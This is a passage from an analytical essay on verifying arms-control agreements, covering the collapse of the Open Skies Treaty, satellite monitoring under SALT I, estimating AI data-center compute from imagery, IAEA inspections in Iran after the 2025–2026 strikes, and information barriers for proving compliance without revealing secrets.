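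Even if the accusation was true, Russia had not broken the treaty by photographing these places. Ford conceded that it was "not a violation per se", but called it deeply corrosive to trust. Lavikainen (2020) notes in *Turbulence in arms control* that the United States did not publish its evidence. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans had insisted on opening every member's whole territory, and that their aircraft photographed Russian infrastructure too. In these replies, the ministry did not deny that Russia used the images to choose targets.

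Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, called the treaty's technology outdated and said that anyone could download commercial satellite images in seconds. American critics of the withdrawal said this contradicted the complaint that the flights gave Russia dangerous information. Both complaints could be true, because images that were useless to the United States might still have helped a country with worse satellites. But Russia could buy sharper commercial images too, and Terry Benedict, a vice admiral who had run the Navy's strategic missile programme, told Congress in 2016 that the flights were of only "incremental value" to Russian intelligence. Russia may well have used the images for targeting, but it could probably have obtained most of the same information without the treaty.

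Sokov points out that the American accusation repeated the Soviet objection of 1955. The governments had switched positions, though the United States was still a much more open society than Russia.

### Washington leaves, then Moscow

The United States gave six months' notice in May 2020 and left the treaty on 22 November. The American government had been divided. In May 2018 James Mattis, the secretary of defense, had told a senator that the treaty remained in the country's "best interests" despite Russia's conduct. He complained, however, that the American aircraft were so old that they completed only 64 per cent of their scheduled flights over Russia in 2017. The Air Force had budgeted for two replacements, but Pompeo argued that new equipment would only increase distrust. The administration ignored a law that required it to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice.

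Shortly before the announcement, sixteen retired European commanders and defence ministers warned that an American exit would favour Russia, which could still fly over American forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. But according to Sokov, Moscow feared that Washington would close its own territory to Russian flights and keep receiving pictures of Russia from its NATO allies.

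Both fears were reasonable. Russia would lose access to the American mainland, but most of its flights had gone to Europe. The United States could no longer make its own flights, though it might still get information from those of other countries. Russia at first acted as though it might stay in the treaty, and in October 2020 it agreed to shift its flights over the United States to Europe.

In November, however, Russia demanded written guarantees that the other members would not pass data to the United States and would allow flights over American bases on their territory. On 22 December it gave them until 1 January to accept, and sixteen European states refused. Sokov observes that a promise not to share data would have achieved little, because the treaty already restricted the data to members, and allies could still share what they learned through NATO's ordinary intelligence exchanges.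 Sokov therefore thinks Moscow wanted a political gesture from Europe, but finds the ultimatum baffling. Russia had already arranged to discuss its demands at a meeting on 25 January, so a deadline over the New Year holiday made agreement less likely.

Moscow then waited to see whether President Biden would rejoin. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the State Department told allies in March 2021 that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message". Biden's government told Russia on 27 May that it would not rejoin. Putin signed the withdrawal law in June, and Russia left on 18 December 2021.

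### What is left of the treaty

The treaty still has 32 members, but the two withdrawals reduced the area it covers by 80 per cent, according to a Belarusian official quoted in BelTA's *MFA* (2025). Belarus remains a member but has no observation aircraft, and says that Germany and Romania refused to discuss letting it use theirs. A review conference in October 2025 ended without a final document. In a statement published in the Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna's *OSCC Review Conference* (2025), the Nordic and Baltic members blamed Belarus and looked forward to full implementation only after Russia's aggression against Ukraine ends.

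Open Skies flights continue, but mostly between friendly states. The German government's arms-control report for 2025, which the Bundestag published in 2026, lists twelve observation flights with German participation. Eight crossed only NATO territory, and the other four went over Georgia or Bosnia and Herzegovina. Bosnia announced another flight over its territory for June 2026, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026). Such flights keep crews trained and preserve contacts between armed forces, but they reveal little that members could not learn by asking one another.

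### Why it collapsed

Unequal gains explain the Soviet refusal in 1955 much better than they explain the American exit. When the United States signed the treaty, it already had better satellites than Russia and accepted that the flights would help other countries more. Russia's digital cameras were new, but they had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as film. The American exit created a new imbalance, which gave Russia a reason to leave, but Sokov finds that Moscow's calculation of costs and benefits had not changed by the time its position hardened in mid-2020, and considers Russia's decision mainly political.

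Russia had failed to comply fully with the treaty, and the United States gave this as its official reason for leaving. But Russia's ban on flights along the Georgian border was ten years old when the United States announced its exit, and Russia had recently relaxed its limit on flights over Kaliningrad slightly. Germany and Sweden, which are much closer to Kaliningrad, preferred to stay in the treaty and keep arguing over compliance. Russia had also stayed in for years while Georgia closed its entire territory to Russian flights.

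Worsening relations fit the timing better. The members had settled earlier quarrels, including one over Russian altitude limits above Chechnya. From 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, Congress regularly attached conditions to funding for the treaty. Lavikainen argues that once the great powers saw each other as competitors, restrictions that might otherwise have been tolerable came to look like serious violations. Lavikainen also blames Russia for making matters worse by demanding something in return for the transparency it knew the West wanted. Sokov puts more of the blame on Washington, where successive governments had lost interest in arms control and came to prefer having no limits to accepting limits on themselves.

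Worsening relations therefore seem the best explanation, but they do not explain why the United States left first. Germany, Sweden and Finland were also on worse terms with Russia, and they stayed. They needed the flights more, whereas the United States could rely on its satellites. Unequal benefits did matter, but how little the United States stood to lose by leaving seems more important than Pompeo's complaint that Russia gained too much. The European members with the most to gain could keep the treaty in force, but they could not make Russia continue to allow their flights.

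## What changes when a state can be watched without consent?

The United States could leave Open Skies without losing much because it needed nobody's permission to use its satellites. When two states can watch each other from orbit, they don't have to bargain over inspectors or flight quotas. Signing a treaty also reveals little more, since the other side would collect the same pictures anyway. Both make an agreement easier to reach. But the watched state can't control what the satellites photograph, or whether its rival uses the pictures to check a promise or to plan an attack.

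### One freeze fails and another succeeds

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a freeze on their strategic nuclear vehicles, the long-range missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. American delegates took the idea to the disarmament talks in Geneva. The plan called for inspectors on the ground, and Time reported that the Communist delegations still dismissed Western inspectors as "NATO spies".

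The American government could not agree on how much inspection it needed. An official history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote for Johnson's White House describes American intelligence on Soviet missiles as excellent. The agency was more willing to rely on this intelligence than the CIA or the Defense Department were. The verification plan the Americans presented in August 1964 left out the number of inspections, partly because of this disagreement and partly as a bargaining tactic. The Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible without inspections, but made no counterproposal.

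Eight years later the two countries did agree on a freeze, without inspectors. The Interim Agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The table's 1972 figures come from the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), which reproduces the text with a commentary.

| | Freeze proposal, 1964 | Interim Agreement, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Missiles, bombers and missile defences | Launchers: missile silos on land and missile tubes on submarines |
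| How to check it | Intelligence, plus an unspecified number of inspections | Intelligence only |
| Who was ahead | The United States | The Soviet Union, with about 1,618 land-based launchers to 1,054 |
| Outcome | No agreement | Signed in May 1972, to last five years |

Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why the freeze talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. This fits the argument in *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that marked the early Cold War. The mere existence of satellites cannot explain the different outcomes, because satellites were already in orbit before the talks began, and Khrushchev remarked in 1963 that both sides could use them to photograph each other.

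By 1972 Washington trusted satellite pictures more, and the negotiators had chosen to limit missile silos, which satellites could see because they are large, take a long time to dig and can't be moved. The agreement banned starting any new land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, without stating how many either side had. To check this, analysts had to notice fresh digging, which is easier than proving that a count is complete. The agreement also barred both sides from making their silos significantly larger, which the delegations agreed meant by more than 10 to 15 per cent.

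The balance of forces had also changed between the two negotiations, so a freeze no longer left the Soviet Union behind in launchers. Comparing the negotiations therefore can't show how much the satellites contributed. They were probably necessary, because Moscow was no more willing to accept inspectors than before, but they might well have achieved nothing if the Soviet Union had still been far behind.

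Limiting only what satellites could see left gaps in the agreement. The United States wanted to ban mobile long-range missiles because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused and the agreement left them out. The American delegation could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Satellites also couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried, so a thousand silos would look the same from orbit whether they held a thousand warheads or three thousand. The agreement let both sides modernize their missiles, and both went on to fit many of them with several warheads each.

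### A promise not to hide

Under Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side would use its own "national technical means" to monitor compliance, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed the same day, contains the same rules (text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

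So even this closed deal depended on some cooperation. Without Article V, either government could have built a roof over a construction site without breaking any limit. In the worked example, A needs a 0.51 chance of noticing an attempt to arm. If A's satellites gave it a 0.6 chance and B's roofs halved that, the deal would fail. Under Article V, an analyst who sees a new roof over a missile site has grounds for a complaint even without knowing what is underneath.

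The ban had a large exception, since neither side had to change how it already built, assembled, converted or overhauled weapons. A shipyard that had always built submarines indoors could continue to do so. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed the importance it attached to Article V where submarines were being fitted out or berthed. The agreement sent such disputes to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

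### Do satellites make attacks rarer?

If satellites make preparations for war hard to hide, they might prevent some wars even without a treaty. The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested this in a 2021 article, which they summarized for the Lowy Institute, using data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010 and on military disputes between states. Countries with satellites were less likely to suffer attacks in major disputes, even after Early and Gartzke accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

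They attribute the result to the openness of satellite spying. A human spy is of little use once everybody knows about him, but a satellite remains useful even when its presence is known. An attacker therefore knows beforehand that it has probably lost the advantage of surprise. When both rivals have satellites, each has less reason to fear a surprise attack and less reason to strike first.

The finding concerns satellites owned by the country that might be attacked. Early and Gartzke accept that satellites also help attackers, but argue that when everybody can see a military advantage, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting. If they are right, some of the peace consists of weaker states giving way, which would satisfy a party seeking advantage. It is also difficult to separate the effect of satellites from the effects of their owners' other traits. For much of the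 period, only a few powerful countries had satellites, and several of them also had nuclear weapons.

In January 2022, as Russian forces massed around Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a conventional invasion. It would need a huge and expensive attack instead, which they thought might make Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the following month. In a later article for 360info, Early and Gartzke compared satellites to security cameras, which record crimes because they don't deter every criminal.

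One failure doesn't refute a statistical finding, and Russia did lose the benefit of surprise. But many observers still thought Putin was bluffing, even though the pictures showed what Russia had assembled. Early and Gartzke had warned that satellites can show what a state is doing but not why.

### Finding a missile in order to destroy it

Satellite images also helped Ukraine once the fighting started. According to Early and Gartzke, the United States supplied timely imagery and intelligence, which Ukrainian troops needed to intercept Russian armoured columns. This was targeting, but it helped the weaker side because that side had a partner with excellent satellites.

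Targeting is more dangerous when the targets are nuclear weapons. Governments put missiles on submarines and trucks so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be fired in reply. Many analysts assumed that an enemy would struggle to find them. Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that these analysts were far too confident. During and after the Cold War, the United States developed substantial means of tracking and targeting submarines and mobile missiles, and had more success than most analysts have recognized. While American diplomats were negotiating limits on Soviet launchers, American intelligence services were working out how to find those launchers in a war.

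This evidence does not count against satellites alone, since navies track submerged submarines mainly by sound. Timing also matters. For verification, a photograph of a missile truck can help confirm a count weeks later, but for targeting, an attacker needs to know where the truck is now. If it drives at 30 kilometres an hour, an hour after the photograph it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. A silo doesn't move, so one good photograph serves both purposes. In principle, states could therefore verify limits on mobile missiles with pictures too old for targeting. But a state that does its own surveillance decides how often to look, and its rival cannot impose a delay.

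In the worked example, suppose that satellites raise A's expected payoff in a fight from 6.5 to 7 and cut B's from 3 to 2.5. A fight still wastes 0.5. B is now weaker without a weapon and has more to gain by arming, so a deal requires A to have a 0.62 chance of detecting an attempt, up from 0.51. If the satellites raise that chance to 0.7, the two can make a deal. But A won't take less than 7, so B can get at most 3, the same as it could have expected from fighting before the satellites went up. The satellites make an agreement possible, but A gets all the benefit. B would gain nothing by refusing to sign, because the satellites would still be overhead.

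### Silos in the Chinese desert

For most of the Cold War, only governments had good satellite images. Commercial images of that quality came on the market around 2000, and since then private analysts have been able to publish what governments would once have kept to themselves. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, point out that governments are no longer the only ones who decide whether to disclose.

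In the best-known example, Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth of the Middlebury Institute in California used images from the company Planet Labs in June 2021 to identify about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China. A few weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, which seemed to have room for about 110 more. Before this construction, China had about 20 silos for its long-range missiles.

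The analysts saw building sites about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, many of them under large domes like those at a known Chinese missile training area. This was strong evidence of silos, but no missiles were visible, and the images didn't show which missile the silos were for, how many warheads each missile would carry, or whether China meant to fill them all. Lewis suggested that China might be planning a shell game, in which it would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to aim at every one. The 230 silos would hold 23 warheads if China filled one in ten with a single-warhead missile, and 690 if it filled them all with three-warhead missiles.

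Under an agreement like SALT I, much of this uncertainty would not have mattered, because the agreement would have counted the silos whether or not they held missiles. The domes might have caused a dispute about concealment, though China could have replied that they kept the dust out. But China had accepted no limit on its silos, so there was no commitment to verify, and better monitoring only showed something alarming in more detail. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said publicly that the discoveries confirmed its warnings about a growing threat.

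If China was trying to protect a small force, the images made that force look large. An agreement could have let China explain what the silos were for, and might have given others a way to check the explanation.

### Estimating computing power from the roof

Private analysts now count AI data centers in much the same way. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database, *AI data centers*, which it updated on 23 November 2026. Earlier that month, it published a report on Huawei's Horinger site in China.

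Analysts start with news reports and satellite images, and then look for permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment reveals large sites, because the heat from thousands of chips must be removed. The analysts use the number and size of the cooling units and fans to estimate how much power the building can draw. They then combine that estimate with whatever they know about the chips to estimate the site's computing capacity. This figure covers only the AI chips at the site, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

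Each step adds some error. Epoch's researchers told TechSpot that estimates based on cooling can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Permits and company statements can narrow that range. A rival government would also want to repeat the analysis itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't detail how to analyse the images, while the firm SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

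The chips are another source of error. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the power available to the computers at one Nebraska site at 237 megawatts and the site's computing capacity at 199,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 equivalents for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two-thirds while computing capacity grew to about four and a half times its earlier level, because newer chips do more with each watt.

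If the site already had the mix of chips that Epoch expects in 2028, its present 237 megawatts would support about 540,000 equivalents instead of 199,000. An analyst estimating from the fans alone, with no knowledge of the chips, could therefore arrive at figures more than five times apart. Epoch has some information about the chips at Omaha, which it believes are several generations of Google's own design, but an analyst looking at a secretive site might have none.

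Satellite images cannot show what the chips in a data center are computing. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. The same building could be training a new model or answering millions of customers' questions, and its fans would run in both cases. Satellites could help check a limit on the number or size of large data centers, much as they checked a limit on silos, but checking a limit on training would require evidence from inside the data centers. Even a limit on large sites would work only as long as several small sites were a poor substitute for a large one.

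Rivals would not be equally easy to watch. Epoch's estimates rely on satellite images, but also on permits, regulatory filings and company statements, which are probably easier to obtain for a site in Nebraska than for one in Inner Mongolia, so the more open country has less left to hide, as it did in 1955.

### Who can turn the pictures off?

Commercial satellite images have given many more people a view from orbit, but the companies that sell them can stop selling. American satellite companies' licences allow the government to restrict what they collect and distribute. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images provided through an American government programme. Washington restored access later that month, but Ukraine had briefly lost a source of wartime intelligence because of a friendly government's decision.

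SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet Labs, whose pictures had revealed the silos near Yumen, restored its supply of strategic imagery of the Middle East in July 2026 after an interruption. During such a gap, governments with their own satellites can keep watching, but journalists, researchers and smaller countries may have to rely on what others tell them. Early and Gartzke similarly point out that a country with its own satellites gets images sooner and decides where to point the camera.

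Article V of SALT I protected the satellites that each party operated but did not cover pictures that a third country might want to buy, so it would not have solved this problem. The United States and China both have reconnaissance satellites and could watch each other's data centers without any company's help. Other governments that wanted to check on both countries might need a guarantee that they could keep buying images, especially in a crisis.

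### Does watching replace a treaty?

The silo fields suggest that watching a state is a poor substitute for reaching an agreement with it. Without an agreed limit, nobody can say whether a new building is a breach, and governments that prepare for the worst will assume the worst about ambiguous evidence. SALT I worked better because the two governments had agreed on what to count and promised not to hide it.

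Satellites help states target each other's forces with or without a treaty, so this danger is a weaker objection to treaties without inspectors than to treaties that require them. A promise not to hide forces is an exception, because a government that gives up camouflage makes its forces easier to hit as well as to count. This matters little for a silo whose position is already known, but a great deal for a missile on a truck, which survives only as long as the enemy can't find it. A weak state that relies on such missiles therefore has a good reason to refuse even a treaty without inspectors.

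## Can a neutral inspector keep secrets from the stronger side?

Some promises still need inspectors because satellites can't see into tunnels, but the inspectors don't have to work for the rival. Two states could let a third party inspect everything and report only whether each of them is complying. Each state would then learn enough to trust the deal without learning anything that would help it in a war.

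A neutral inspector can do its job only if it reports any cheating it finds and protects the rest of what it knows from bribery, hacking and simple requests for more detail.

In the worked example, A's satellites give it a 0.2 chance of noticing that B is trying to arm, and inspections would raise this to 0.6. With *a* at 1, A's own inspectors would also raise its prospects in a fight from 6.5 to 6.9, above the 6.72 at which the deal fails. If a third party inspects instead, the deal survives as long as less than about 56 per cent of the collateral information reaches A. There is less room for silence about cheating, since the third party must report at least 77 per cent of the attempts that it detects and A's satellites miss, even if nothing leaks. If half the collateral information leaks, this minimum rises to 88 per cent, because the leak weakens B and gives B more to gain from a weapon.

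However, B has to guess how much the inspector leaks, because an inspector cannot prove that it has never leaked, just as a state cannot prove that it has no hidden factory. If B suspects that 70 per cent gets through, it will turn away even an inspector that leaks nothing.

### Tips from states with spies

The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the best-known inspector of this kind. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the agency's three streams of information: what a state declares, what inspectors collect themselves, and other material, including whatever governments volunteer about one another. The agency's analysts look for inconsistencies among them. Inspectors can check a declared plant without outside help, but to find an undeclared one they often need a tip from a government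 with spies or good satellites.

Such governments hesitate to give tips. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal that another state is breaking the rules, but fear exposing their sources and methods. Publishing a satellite photograph shows how sharp the camera is, and quoting a telephone call alerts the speaker that the phone is tapped. An international body can ease the dilemma if it can act on intelligence while keeping it secret. Carnegie and Carson studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that as the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider rights of access from 1997, which could explain part of the fall.

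An inspector that keeps secrets well may detect more, but the secrets belong to the states that supplied them, which gives those states some leverage. A government can pass on what it knows about its enemies and keep quiet about its friends. Even if each tip is accurate, the inspections will then be lopsided. The accused state often can't examine the original evidence, since that would expose the source. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification.

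States may also want the inspector to stay silent about cheating. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can weaken a set of rules by revealing how many states break them and how threatening the violations are. Governments that understand this publicize violations selectively. At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments, not the inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its obligations, so politics affects the decision even when the inspectors have done their job.

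### What the 2015 deal opened

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz every day, watch the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and follow uranium from the mine onwards. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency access to more places and information. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of monitoring the deal and applying the protocol at €10.4 million a year, which was cheap by military standards.

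Military bases stayed outside routine inspection. If the agency suspected undeclared work anywhere, it had to give its reasons, and Iran could propose another way of settling the question. If the two could not agree within 14 days, a joint commission had seven more days to decide by majority vote, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran could therefore delay access for up to 24 days.

Austin Long, co-author of the study of how the United States learned to track Soviet missiles, argued in 2015 that Americans who wanted to bomb Iran should support the nuclear deal, because inspections would give the United States a better picture of Iran's facilities and therefore better targets if the deal broke down. The same reasoning gave Iran a reason to refuse the deal.

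The United States left the deal in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed the centrifuge workshops to inspectors. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors had been without their most revealing access for four years. The main plants' locations had been public for much longer. Western intelligence services exposed the buried plant at Fordow in 2009, so that information went from spies to inspectors.

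Another plant, at Isfahan, fits Long's argument less well. Iran told the agency about it just before the war, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began. They never went, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Iran says the plant was also attacked. If so, the attackers did not learn its location from an inspector's visit. Years of inspections may still have helped the people choosing targets, but they could have chosen most of the targets without inspections.

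### From the finding to the bombing

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by Director General Rafael Grossi, describes what happened over the following year.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The agency's board finds that Iran has not complied with its safeguards agreement |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three on 22 June; the agency withdraws its inspectors by the end of the month |
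| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on procedures for new inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The board passes a resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium, and Iran ends the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again, two days after US–Iranian talks that Grossi attended |
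| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr power plant |

Before the first attack, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms of this. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. Since the war, the agency has been unable to say how much is left or where it is, so the strikes that damaged Iran's enrichment plants also ended the best outside count of its uranium.

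### Leaks and accusations

Iran has accused the agency of providing cover for the attacks. Iran's foreign ministry said that Grossi's critical report of 31 May 2025 led to the board's finding, and that Israel then used the finding as a pretext. Grossi replied at the time that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that its reports were no basis for military action. The dates prove little, because an air campaign takes time to plan.

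However, Israel, one of the attackers, helped decide where the agency looked by supplying some of the leads behind the finding. Its agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Benjamin Netanyahu publicly named a site for inspectors to visit. The inspectors took their own samples there and found traces of uranium that Iran never explained to their satisfaction.

The accusation that the agency gave secrets to Israel has much weaker support. In June 2025 Iranian state media published what they said were captured Israeli documents showing that the agency had passed on the names of Iranian scientists. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed this.

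The agency's confidential reports to member states regularly reach journalists. Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, described one on the day it circulated. These leaks show that a document sent to many governments won't stay secret, but not that raw inspection data leak in the same way. The agency has also said that Iran obtained and analysed some of its confidential documents, so the inspected party can penetrate an inspector too. In Iraq, Coe and Vaynman report, the CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams. Iran can find the possibility of a repeat alarming without proof that it has happened.

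By November 2026 Iran was also making an argument that did not depend on misconduct by inspectors. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), Iran told member states that information from inspections could reach the United States through its seat on the board and help it plan attacks. The board's resolution of November 2025 gives this argument some force. Five months after one of its members had bombed the sites, the board asked Grossi to report the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, as well as its stock of centrifuges. Inspectors need those details to establish that nothing is missing, but the same details would be very useful to an attacker choosing targets.

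Iran also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iranian nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel. AFP's *US announces $20 million reward for intel on Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) had reported the offer earlier that month. The offer put a public price on the kind of information inspectors have, though it was not aimed at them.

### The agency's answer and Iran's conditions

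Iran also complains that the agency has never condemned the strikes. On the first day of the war, Grossi told the board that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. He also cited resolutions in which the agency's member states called armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities a violation of international law, but Iran wanted an explicit condemnation. On access, the agency says that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but that Iran can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

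A US–Iranian memorandum in June 2026 briefly seemed to offer a way out. Grossi expected inspections to follow, but a senior Iranian diplomat quoted in Xinhua's *IAEA head says "initial exchange" held with Iran over nuclear inspections* (2026) ruled out visits to the bombed sites before a final agreement and an end to sanctions. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and because both can veto council action, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described such action as unlikely. France, Germany, Britain and the United States pointed out in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the agency's statute had required this step since the finding of June 2025. The board had waited more than a year to give Iran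 time. The inspector had met the first condition by reporting what it found, but its report produced no agreed response.

In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said its inspectors could return at short notice. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board meeting on 19 November and said no technical reason prevented access. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. Ten days after the meeting, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes (PressTV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

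A visit to a bombed plant would show the attackers what had survived and what to hit next, so Iran would have reason to refuse whether it had nothing to hide or had moved its uranium to a secret workshop. But its list of conditions suggests that it is using access as a bargaining chip as well as protecting secrets. PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reported in August that Eslami wanted an approved procedure for inspecting sites in wartime, which might make visits safer. Iran's other conditions include a condemnation and an end to sanctions, neither of which would protect any information.

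### What protection costs in detection

The simplest way for a state to protect its secrets is to choose its inspectors. States can reject individual inspectors under their safeguards agreements, and in the 2015 nuclear deal Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which excluded Americans. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in Iran. An inspector who can spot a suspicious change in an enrichment plant's pipework is hard to replace, and is quite likely to come from a country that enriches uranium. Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty, and the United States keeps its seat on the agency's board even if Americans are excluded from inspection teams.

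Managed access lets the host cover equipment, limit routes or close some rooms, as long as inspectors can still answer their question. How much this weakens an inspection depends on who chooses what stays hidden. Suppose a base has 50 buildings and a banned workshop in one of them. If inspectors may enter ten buildings picked at random, they have a 20 per cent chance of finding the workshop, and five visits raise this to 67 per cent. The host exposes only a fifth of the base each time. But if the host may choose one building to close, it can close the workshop, and the chance falls to zero however often inspectors return. They can then only treat the closed building as evidence, which is easy to misread, as happened in Iraq.

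Delay can also weaken an inspection. Traces of uranium can last for years, so a 24-day delay might not be enough for a state to hide that it had handled uranium in an undeclared building, but it would be enough to remove computers or equipment for testing explosives. At the Parchin military base in 2015, Iran took the samples itself under the agency's monitoring. The agency concluded that years of building work there had already seriously undermined its ability to check what had happened.

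An inspector can also restrict its own staff's access to data. This limits what one spy or hacker can steal, but an analyst who sees only the satellite pictures can't notice that they contradict a declaration. Krawec considers such cross-checking essential to the agency's work. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly file confidential lists of their hardware with a central body, but rates this as hard to carry out because no such body exists. Outside evaluators at AI companies already have to balance access against secrecy on a smaller scale.

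The agency could report only that inspectors had accounted for all 440.9 kilograms of Iran's missing uranium. This would answer whether any had been diverted without revealing where the uranium is, although the board has asked for its location. An instrument that displayed only the result would reveal even less. But someone would have to take the instrument to the uranium, and American and Israeli satellites could track the vehicle there.

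## Can compliance be proved without revealing anything else?

An instrument that showed only whether inspectors could account for all of Iran's uranium would provide structured transparency. Eric Drexler suggested the name recently, but the practice is old. A secret ballot shows who won an election without showing how anybody voted, and a sniffer dog can clear a suitcase without anyone opening it.

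*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) explains why ordinary checks reveal much more than the fact being checked. One reason is that the fact is often hard to separate from other information. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows the doorman everything else on the card, and a date of birth cut out of the card would convince nobody. The holder also can't control what the doorman does with the information afterwards. A trusted third party could read the card and report only the holder's age, but it would then know everything on the card and somebody would have to watch it, which is much the same complaint that Iran makes about the IAEA.

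### Five requirements for one container

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five properties. To see what each one adds, suppose that B has agreed to remove plutonium from its weapons programme, and A wants to know whether a sealed container holds at least two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. B will let A have the answer, but wants to keep the exact amount, shape and composition secret.

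| Property | What it requires | For the container |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody who handles the information can read it | The detector's readings stay inside the instrument, out of the inspectors' sight |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backwards from the answer to the secrets | A green or red light doesn't give away the exact weight |
| Input verification | The recipient can confirm where the information came from | A knows that the readings come from this container and not from a recording |
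| Output verification | The recipient can confirm that the calculation was the agreed one | A knows that green means two kilograms or more, and that B hasn't wired the light to stay on |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of the others who have a stake in it | Neither side can move the threshold or add a question by itself |

The privacy properties mainly protect B, and the verification properties mainly protect A. These properties conflict because the simplest way for A to be sure of the readings is to look at them.

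Cryptography can ease the conflict for digital records. A government could sign a separate statement that a licence holder is over 18, and a doorman could check the signature without seeing anything else. But plutonium has no signature to check, so somebody has to measure it with a machine that either side may have tampered with.

### A green light that both sides can believe

An information barrier measures something secret and displays only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Engineers have worked on these devices mainly for nuclear warheads. Secrecy about warheads is partly a legal duty, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other countries acquire the bomb.

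The host has to be sure that the device won't store or transmit what it measures, a check that Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call certification. The inspector has to be sure that the light reflects a genuine measurement, which they call authentication. Measures that reassure one side tend to worry the other. A device the inspectors bring may contain a hidden recorder, and one the host supplies may light up without measuring anything. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host can't safely let the inspectors take the device apart, because its memory may still hold the secrets.

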